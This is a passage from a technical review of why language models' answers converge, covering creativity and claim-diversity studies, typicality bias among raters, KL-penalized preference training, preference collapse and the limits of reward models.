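### Models compared with people

Some simpler tasks do have a human baseline. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different developer. In one test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. The average embedding distance was 0.74 between two people's lists and 0.46 between two models' lists. Individually, the models' ideas scored about as high for originality as people's. The models' answers were also more alike than people's on the other two tests.

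Wenger and Kenett checked whether shared phrasing explained the difference by counting only one-word uses. The gap shrank but remained, at 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible raised their distance on the full lists from 0.46 to 0.58. Some human participants may secretly have used chatbots, but that would make people look more alike and understate the gap.

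In a further test with more objects, five Llama models differed from one another almost as much as the seven unrelated models did (0.441 against 0.445). Switching to another developer's model therefore added little variety. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and listing uses for a fork is a narrow task. *The One-Word Census* (2026) counts exact matches between one-word answers instead of using embeddings. It compares 105 models with a human population and also finds that models converge.

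### Counting claims about the world

For factual questions, variety means how many different things a reader learns. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They used Llama 3.1 70B to split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims. Another model grouped claims that imply each other, so that two wordings of the same fact count once.

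From the groups, Wright and colleagues computed the Hill–Shannon diversity,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i. Like the Vendi Score, D is an effective number, in this case of different claims. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, the researchers cut the samples down until each covered about the same estimated share of what its source would say.

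Every model was less diverse than a simple web search, represented by up to 40 pages from Google. The search results contained an average of 3,110 effectively different claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less diverse than search. A University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5. The real gap between search and the models is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the models' samples.

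Larger models produced fewer different claims. Medium-sized models scored about 910, small ones about 219 higher, and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so return to the same material. Small models might also score higher by making a different mistake each time, because the method doesn't check whether claims are true. Letting models use search results raised the score by about 657, from roughly 940.

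The scores also rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But each score measures the breadth of a single model, so it doesn't measure how much different models overlap. Two models could make the same 2,600 distinct claims about the Berlin Wall.

Studies that compare models with one another are less encouraging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) finds that answers to creative prompts, including the 100 from Infinity-Chat, have grown more similar since 2023. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied 25 measures to models from 2024 to 2026. Overall embedding similarity between models rose, which on its own would have suggested simple convergence, but the models grew further apart in wording and in the details of their content. On most of the measures, each model also repeated itself more.

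### Why might models agree?

Preference training could make models alike if raters everywhere reward the same kind of answer. But the similarity has at least three other possible causes, and Jiang and colleagues don't determine which are responsible. Developers pretrain their models on overlapping collections of web text. They also fine-tune them on other models' outputs, as Olmo 3's developers did, and two models trained on the same model's outputs can inherit the same habits. Finally, developers use similar training methods, often with the same public datasets, to produce the same kind of helpful assistant.

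Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the tendency begins in pretraining. They first tested versions of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 on the 100 Infinity-Chat requests. After SFT, the average similarity among each model's answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers after SFT and at the end of training.

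They then asked three base models to complete metaphors. When the text began "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's completions ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." before that sentence, as a chatbot might, the completions became much more uniform. The table shows each base model's most common comparison under this second prompt, with its share of 100 completions.

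| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Before assistant training, all three models used a shadow to represent doubt and a bridge to represent language, so preference training cannot have directly caused this agreement.

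Fortier and colleagues also tried to introduce new metaphors through SFT. They added one example comparing time to a sandwich to a training set of nearly a thousand examples. The fine-tuned model did not adopt the comparison and still chose a river in 48% of cases. But one example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor more frequent. They conclude that SFT can amplify a shared habit but not introduce one. This is too strong, because in their own results the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time once the example appeared five to seven times.

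The base-model result also doesn't show that human writing alone is the source. Recent pretraining data contains chatbot output, so a chatbot's opening phrase may lead a base model to imitate existing assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. Later training may also affect which answer is most common. Two of the three base models produced the thief more often, whereas the finished models in Jiang and colleagues' data produced the river 20 times as often. This is only weak evidence because the prompts and models differ.

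To separate the causes, researchers would need several base models pretrained on text that overlaps as little as possible, some of it written before chatbots existed. They would fine-tune one copy of each on answers by many different people and another on the answers of a single shared teacher model, then give some copies preference training. At every stage, they would compare how often different models express the same idea with how often different people do. Fortier and colleagues came closest to this, but when they compared training stages, they measured similarity only within each model.

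If overlapping text is the main cause of agreement, base models that learned from different text should agree less, and the difference should persist through later training. If imitation is the main cause, agreement should jump among models trained to imitate the same teacher. If preference training is the main cause, agreement should rise at that stage even without a shared teacher, and training on judgements from two groups with different tastes should make the models' answers diverge.

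## Do human raters favour familiar answers?

Raters everywhere might share a preference for the familiar. Zhang and colleagues, whose coffee jokes served as an example earlier, use the term typicality bias for raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. They consider it a fundamental and pervasive cause of mode collapse, and they kept that claim in the version they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

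### Why familiar text might please

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed that people come to like things merely because they have encountered them before, now called the mere-exposure effect. *Old Proverbs in New Skins*, a brain-imaging study of reworded proverbs, recounts that he also found common words to have more pleasant connotations than rare ones. A popular explanation is processing fluency, the idea that familiar things take less mental effort and that this ease feels slightly good. The review *Fluency, prediction and motivation* reports, for example, that people like brands more, and buy more from them, when their names are easier to pronounce. Zhang and colleagues also cite availability, the tendency to judge things that come to mind easily as more common or more likely. Availability mainly concerns belief, so it would affect whether an answer seems true more than whether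 raters like it.

None of this guarantees a bias in ratings of chatbot answers. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 mere-exposure experiments found a modest average effect (a correlation of 0.26), which was strongest when people saw unfamiliar things briefly. Raters, by contrast, read whole answers at their own pace. People also enjoy novelty, especially in art, and *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference* describes familiarity and novelty as competing influences. But a rater who sees a joke once can't tell that the model gives everyone the same one, so repetition doesn't lower the ratings of single answers.

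### The model and its test

Zhang and colleagues write the reward that raters' choices imply as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p₀(y) + ε

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and p₀(y), the probability that a base model gives it, stands in for familiarity. The number α is the strength of the bias. The term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

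Estimating α requires answers that are equally good but not equally familiar. Zhang and colleagues looked for such answers in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset in which about 200 people in the United States rated answers from a single model. The raters scored each answer separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating.

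Raters chose the more familiar answer more often than not. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer whose average log-probability was one standard deviation higher won about 59% of the time, compared with 50% with no effect. When Zhang and colleagues used 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, α fell only slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

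The paper's appendix adds four more datasets and five base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52–62% of pairs. The figures were lowest for TL;DR, a set of human judgements of summaries. One base model gave 51.6% there, which is within sampling error of an even split. GPT-4 made the judgements in another dataset, UltraFeedback, so it is not evidence about people. The analysis also did not match the answers on correctness, so some preferred answers may simply have been better.

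### From a slight bias to one dominant joke

Putting the biased reward into the closed form for the best possible distribution shows what such a bias would do:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) × log p₀(y))

where ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β, so it merges with the first:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is zero, the power is 1 and equally good answers keep the proportions they started with. If α is positive, the power is greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already more common.

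Suppose everyone finds four jokes equally funny, but their base probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027, 0.0034 and 0.0001, which rescale to about 80%, 17%, 2% and 0.1%. The effective number of different jokes falls from 3.1 to 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tie-breaker because real differences in quality can outweigh it. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the power is again 3. If the rarest joke is better than the most common one, tuning makes the two equally frequent when raters would choose the rarer joke on merit in 56% of comparisons without the bias, or 67% with it. On a factual question, where raters might choose the right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, the reward gap multiplies the odds of the right answer by more than a billion, and familiarity hardly matters. The bias should therefore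 matter most for jokes, stories and other requests with many answers of similar quality.

This mechanism would make answers both less varied and more typical. Every rater could share the bias, so the effect doesn't require a majority to overrule a minority. Equally good answers would also keep their original order of frequency, which can be tested. Two earlier examples don't fit this well, though neither is a proper test of preference training. text-davinci-002 had a different favourite random number from the base model davinci, and finished models prefer the river, while two of three base models favoured the thief.

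### Bias or good judgement?

The main weakness of the test is that equally correct answers can still differ in quality. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, meaning consistency and clarity of expression, and these scores correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. Zhang and colleagues did not match the pairs on coherence, so their α may partly measure a preference for clear writing. Wang and colleagues even used a text's probability under a base model as an automatic measure of coherence, the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues use to test for bias. Also matching pairs on the dataset's coherence ratings would help to separate a preference for clear writing from a preference for familiar text.

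HelpSteer's tasks make this problem worse, because many of them ask for a summary, a rewrite or information extracted from a supplied text. An improbable answer has often strayed from the text, and raters are right to mark it down. More generally, *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out that we should expect probability and reward to rise together whenever the reward reflects quality and the language model is well calibrated. Unbiased raters would therefore also produce a positive α, unless the comparison holds quality fixed.

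For creative writing, there is some evidence that raters favour novelty instead. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to mark novel expressions in fiction by people and by models. The researchers then used GPT-5 to count such expressions in other passages. In 450 comparisons, expert writers tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions for its length, with an odds ratio of 1.88. In 450 comparisons by members of the public, the tendency was weaker (1.24) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

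This is not a direct refutation. The experts compared human passages with machine-written ones, which differ in many ways besides novelty. The professional writers also rarely called an expression novel if it made no sense or did not fit its context, so the result applies only to unusual expressions that do both, which are rare. Saakyan and colleagues found that 91% of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences did not count as creative. In text by two OLMo models, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context, but human writing showed no such link. HelpSteer's answers all came from a model, so its raters may have had good reason to distrust unusual ones.

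In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate continuations of exactly 30 tokens. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, because the most probable texts tended to repeat themselves. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples lay beyond that point. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, similarly found that well-rated text tends to be about as predictable as normal language. Raters may like normally predictable text without wanting it to be as predictable as possible, whereas a constant α assumes that more predictability is always better.

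### Length, and the unknown exponent

The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the test uses the average log-probability per token. This difference can reverse the result because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, and preferred answers tend to be longer, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities while studying a different question, whether preference-tuned models learn to rank answers as raters do. On two datasets of human judgements of chatbot answers, base models gave the preferred answer a higher average probability per token in 50–54% of pairs, but a higher probability as a whole in only 40–47%. On upvoted Reddit comments, the per-token result reversed, from 56–58% in the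 training data to 41–45% in the test data.

These figures, from an earlier and independent team, suggest that any general preference for probable text is weak. They do not rule out a bias among equally good answers, because Chen and colleagues did not match answers on quality. Later papers mostly cite the typicality bias finding instead of retesting it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) calls typicality bias a root cause of mode collapse, and Skobelev and colleagues also cite it when discussing why preference training reduces variety.

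The switch from averages to whole answers also makes the strength of the effect very uncertain. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives a power of 6.7, which would raise the most common of the four jokes from 50% to about 97%. But if raters respond to the average per token, we have to divide the effect by the number of tokens. For a 20-token joke, the power is then about 1.3, and the most common joke rises only to 56%. HelpSteer's answers average about 500 characters, or very roughly 110 tokens, which gives a power of about 1.05.

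Even these figures assume that α and β are on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from ratings of separate answers, while developers choose β to suit their own reward model, whose scores may be on a different scale. The formula also uses the same model to measure familiarity and as the starting point of training. Training normally starts from the SFT model, so the bias would pull toward the answers that are most probable under the base model, which may no longer be the most probable under the SFT model. If they differ, a small bias could at first increase variety.

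The test supports a preference for more probable text in HelpSteer, but not the claim that this preference plays a central role in mode collapse. That claim rests on the derivation. An experiment could test it by training two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with the original judgements and one with judgements corrected for familiarity, and comparing the variety of their answers. A bias in preference judgements also can't directly explain why Olmo 3's Think line lost variety during SFT.

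### Raters, reward models and AI judges

A reward model could favour common text even if its human raters did not. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Common words scored higher than rare ones, even after accounting for how positive the words were. Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, but the preference need not have come from people. Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some reward model biases to the probabilities in those pretrained models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also finds that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Choosing less biased raters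 would not remove a preference inherited this way.

Some stock answers have a more mundane source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on why the name Elias and a lighthouse recur in machine-written stories. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Language models now make many of the preference judgements, and they may favour predictable text more strongly than people do. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that AI judges gave more predictable text higher ratings than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it. Predictability explains only part of AI judges' preferences, though. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model chose between answers in different languages. Its preferences correlated only moderately with predictability (about 0.3 to 0.4), and a bias toward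 English remained after accounting for predictability.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI judges' blind ratings of the same stories. Human ratings of human and machine-written stories differed significantly on only two of 11 aspects of creativity. The AI judge's ratings differed significantly on all 11 and strongly favoured the machine-written stories. However, *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) finds that language models put more weight on novelty than on usefulness when rating an idea's creativity. An AI judge may therefore reward different things when asked which answer is more creative than when asked which is more helpful, and preference datasets usually record judgements of helpfulness.

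## Why does training turn a slight preference into a near-certain answer?

The training objective can narrow a model's answers during preference fine-tuning even if raters have no bias toward familiar text and the reward model learns their preferences perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues worked out what would happen if training solved this objective exactly. As in the coffee example, training would multiply the starting odds of answer A over answer B by exp(reward gap/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The effect depends on whether the two answers differ in reward, in starting probability or in both.

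### Small gaps, enormous odds

If A and B start out equally likely, only their rewards determine how likely each becomes relative to the other. GX-Chen and colleagues take a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, a value they describe as common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means raters choose A only 52.5% of the time. But the gap divided by β is 100, so A becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as B.

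*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) expresses the same result in terms of votes. Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The paper reports that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the ideal trained model would give answer A if A and B started out equally likely.

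| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it is small when a model drops only a few alternatives. If a model starts with two equally likely answers, A and B, and ends up always giving A, its KL divergence from the starting model is log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.07 units of reward. If 60% of raters prefer A, always giving A raises the average reward by 0.20, which outweighs the penalty.

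Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty's double role. It keeps answers plausible under the starting model and favours spreading probability over many answers. A single number, β, sets the strength of both effects, so a developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the raters also weakens the incentive for variety.

Some of this sharpening is useful. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference judgements in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and note that much of the disagreement is probably random error. If 40% of raters chose the worse answer because they misread the question, nobody would want the model to give that answer 40% of the time. The objective treats such mistakes the same as real differences in taste, so it suppresses both.

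### When the rarer answer wins

If two answers have the same reward, as correct answers usually do in RL with verifiable rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative odds don't change, whatever the value of β. If a model starts out giving one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the distribution that maximizes the objective keeps the ratio at 15 to 1. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same result for a set of equally good options.

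When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely after training. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and a better one has a reward of 1.0 but starts out nearly seven times less likely. The two become equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in starting log-probability, which is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15, the common answer is still more likely, by 56 to 44. At β = 0.10, the better one is more likely, by 65 to 35, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

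A weak penalty narrows the output, but it can also bring out excellent answers that the starting model almost never gives. Suppose one answer in a million is brilliant, the rest are ordinary, and raters prefer the brilliant one 80% of the time, or 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the brilliant answer's odds by 4 to the 10th power, about 1.05 million, so it would rise from one in a million to about half of all outputs.

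For this to happen in practice, the reward model has to score the brilliant answer higher, and the model has to produce that answer during training. RLHF uses answers sampled from the model, so an answer that appears once in a million attempts may never come up. The formula, by contrast, assumes that training covers every possible answer.

### A median in the literal sense

Suppose 35% of raters want a simple explanation, 30% want a moderately technical one and 35% want a highly technical one. Suppose also that raters who want either extreme prefer the moderate explanation to the opposite extreme, and that raters who want the moderate one are evenly split between the extremes. The moderate explanation then beats the simple one by 65 to 35, because everyone outside the simple group prefers it. It beats the highly technical one by the same margin, and the two extremes tie.

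Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65–35 split gives a reward lead of log(65/35), or 0.62. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the middling answer becomes (65/35)^10, or 488, times as likely as each of the other two. It then makes up 99.6% of the outputs, although 70% of the raters preferred one of the others. This happens even though no rater is biased and the raters who like the middling answer best are the smallest of the three groups.

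Almost always giving the middling answer is not obviously bad if the model can't tell who is asking. If the model gave the three answers in proportion to the size of the groups, a random user would get their favourite 33.5% of the time instead of 30%, but they would also get their least favourite 35% of the time. The middling answer is nobody's least favourite. It is worse to give the middling answer when the question makes clear that the user is a beginner or a specialist, or when a dissatisfied user asks again and gets the same answer. "Middling" here also describes only how technical the answer is, so the answer could still be excellent.

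The pull toward the middle comes from the raters' second choices. The objective amplifies whichever answer wins the comparisons, and that is the median answer only when raters at each extreme prefer the middle to the opposite extreme. If they ranked the middle answer last, it would lose to each extreme by 70 to 30 and practically disappear.

### Votes don't record how much people care

Which answer wins depends on how the reward model combines the judgements of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. It proves that the fitted rewards rank answers by their average probability of beating another answer, which is the Borda count mentioned earlier. The proof assumes unlimited data,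 randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. In the three-group example, the middling answer wins 65% of its comparisons on average and each extreme wins 42.5%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains ten. Mentioning the grant would help by 1.2 units per student on average, but 80% of comparisons would favor leaving it out. If β is 0.1 and the answers with and without the grant start out equally likely, the trained chatbot mentions it about once in a million times.

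Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. But they show that the fitted rewards do rank answers by average benefit when the hidden factors add the same kind of random variation to every answer. They also note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can protect against the danger of letting a small group with very strong wishes decide.

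Hidden context can also be the instruction that raters followed. HH-RLHF combines judgements of which answer is more helpful with judgements of which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then used them to score safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the combined one in 25%. The combined model's intermediate figure is consistent with the theorem, but almost any way of averaging the two sets of judgements would also give an intermediate figure.

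The Borda result explains the reward model's ranking of answers, but whether the top answer takes nearly all of the output depends on β.

### Matching the raters instead of maximizing the reward

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model practically ignores minority preferences. Its starting example is a 51–49 split, which becomes 100–0 if training maximizes the reward with no penalty.

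One argument against the KL penalty as a solution is that it brings in the starting model's preferences. Even with β = 1 and a perfect reward model, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model finds the two answers equally likely. If the starting model favours the minority's answer by 90 to 10, the trained model gives the majority's answer only about 10% of the time. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters like it.

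To test whether such lopsided starting probabilities occur, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one answer was far more probable than the other. They suggest that length may be responsible, since longer answers are less probable. This makes the result weaker evidence about opinions, because a model can express the same view in a huge number of long answers, each very improbable. A large gap in probability between two answers therefore doesn't show that the model rarely expresses the view in the less probable one.

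Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The best possible distribution becomes

p(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z

With this change, a 51–49 split among raters gives a 51–49 split in the output, regardless of the starting model. Xiao and colleagues recommend it only for questions with no single correct answer. Even for those, the output follows the reward model's scores, not the share of people who like each answer best. In the three-group example, the model would give the middling answer 48% of the time and each extreme 26%, although only 30% of raters like the middling one best.

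The first version of the method produced gibberish, because almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and there was no KL penalty to keep the model close to normal language. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied matching only to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

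This version reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and by 41% on OPT-1.3B. But reproducing raters' preferences more faithfully is a different goal from producing more varied text, and this version didn't make the outputs more varied by the paper's own measure. In the Llama comparison behind the 29% figure, entropy was 0.79 with matching and 1.05 with ordinary RLHF, and the answers were more than twice as long.

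### The advantage of already being common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem in reward maximization itself. In reinforcement learning, a model learns about an answer only when it produces it. A common answer comes up more often in training and so receives more reinforcement, which makes it still more common. For the simplest case, in which a model chooses directly among a fixed set of answers, they derive

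rate of change of log(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

Here a is the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the model's current outputs. If A and B are equally good, they have equal advantages, and the more common answer's lead in probability grows.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer, A, 40% of the time and another, B, 20% of the time, and is wrong in the remaining 40%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Solving the equation gives these shares as training proceeds:

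| | A | B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Later | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Later still | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Near the end | 91% | 8% | 0.5% |

At first, A gains nearly all the probability that the wrong answers lose. It then starts to displace B, although both earn the same reward. The change slows as errors disappear, because a model that is always right has no answers better than its average. Sinha and colleagues say the odds grow exponentially, but they grow much more slowly when the answers are equally good. Their abstract also ties the change to the difference in reward, which would mean no drift in this example. Their theorem describes the change correctly.

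In one grid experiment, 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 lead to another, and both goals earn the same reward. The agent found both goals early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 paths, even with a bonus for exploration. A language model might similarly favor an idea it can word in many ways over one it can word in only a few.

One remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled batch, which cancels the advantage of being common. It was tested on Gemma 3 4B using puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions. On a three-dimensional reconstruction task, the model recovered 32% of the solutions after ordinary training and 90% after training with the scaled reward. On a task about inferring causes, it recovered 16% after ordinary training and between 18% and 44% with the scaled reward, depending on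 the settings.

The method requires counting how often each answer occurs, which is easy for a puzzle and hard for an essay. It is also designed to produce answers in proportion to their rewards. An answer with a reward of 1.0 would appear only slightly more often than one with a reward of 0.9, so the method loses most of the amplification that can make excellent answers more common.

### One case, several predictions

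All these explanations work without biased raters, but they make different predictions about two equally good answers, A and B. The predictions below assume that A starts out twice as common as B.

| Training | Final ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| Reward with a KL penalty, solved exactly | 2 to 1 |
| Reward alone, following Sinha and colleagues' equation | A takes over |
| Preference matching | 1 to 1 |
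| Inverse probability scaling | 1 to 1 |

GX-Chen et al. and Xiao et al. accept the same formula for the KL-penalized case, and both consider the unchanged 2-to-1 ratio a fault because nobody prefers A. To fix it, GX-Chen et al. raise the rewards of rare good answers, while Xiao et al. drop the starting model from the target. Sinha et al. argue that the KL penalty counteracts the collapse but doesn't remove its cause.

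Their claim that collapse is inevitable holds only without a KL penalty. They write that their equation applies with or without the penalty as long as the objective is expected reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective. Other theoretical work supports this reading. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) both conclude that, without a KL penalty, the correct answers or strategies that were most likely at the start come to dominate. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) adds that the penalty preserves some variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy.

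### How far does real training go?

One objection is that no developer trains a model all the way to the optimum, where the odds are 10^43 to 1, so real training may move a model only a small part of the way there. GX-Chen and colleagues' own results support this objection. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model, using two standard algorithms, and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, both well within the margin of error. Embedding distance fell from 0.22 to 0.19, a modest loss of diversity that left the model far from repeating a single answer.

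Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the target itself is biased. This is true, but they don't measure how much bias remains. If training stops early enough, the remaining bias could be too small to matter.

But stopping short of the optimum doesn't always protect variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick randomly between 1 and 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their starting ratio. In practice, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues say that the objective induces collapse regardless of the algorithm. This experiment suggests that the path training takes also matters, as Sinha and colleagues argue.

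*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another reason why training might overshoot. Ideally, training would remove the starting model's wrong answers and leave everything else unchanged, but a neural network may be unable to represent the resulting distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, the most accurate may be ones that repeat a few safe answers, and a small β pushes training toward them. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

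β alone is a poor guide to how strong the effect will be. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so a β of 0.01 can be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another. The theory also doesn't explain why summaries became less varied when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty.

Some training recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, omits it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. If all correct answers earn the same reward and there is no penalty, every mixture of correct answers is equally optimal, including a perfectly even one. The course of training, rather than the objective, then determines how much variety survives. Sinha and colleagues' mechanism is therefore most relevant to these recipes, but real runs may be too short for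 it to have much effect. The last stage of Olmo 3's training, which also had no KL penalty, changed overall variety only slightly.

Researchers have not settled what causes the narrowing in such runs. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero to isolate the effect of maximizing reward, and proposes shifting the updates so that correct answers become equally common. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to random variation that builds up over long training, whichever algorithm developers use. It also cites work that traces the narrowing to the limits some algorithms place on each update, or to model architecture.

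## Can reward models tell excellent answers from good ones?

Training can make a rare, brilliant answer common only if the reward model scores it above the ordinary ones. RewardBench, a widely used test set, mostly tests whether a reward model detects unsafe answers, factual errors and ignored instructions. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Discretizing Reward Models* that the best reward models agree with human annotators on 94% of its comparisons, but this is little evidence that they can tell an excellent answer from a good one. Reward models get little training in that task.

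### Few examples at the top

Developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers from the language model they want to improve. If one answer in a hundred is excellent, about one pair in 50 contains an excellent answer and a lesser one, and only one in 10,000 contains two excellent answers. The other 98% teach the reward model to tell bad answers from adequate ones.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether reward models can pick the better of two texts when neither contains errors. They collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts by language models, in English and Chinese, and removed texts with mistakes and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. In a typical English pair, one text scored 3 and the other 2. Four standard reward models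 picked the annotators' favourite in 52.7% of cases on average, and 14 language models acting as judges did so in 53.9%, while guessing would give 50%. Two of the reward models have identical accuracy in seven of the eight English genres, which looks like a copying error, but excluding the English results for one of them raises the reward models' average only to 53.5%.

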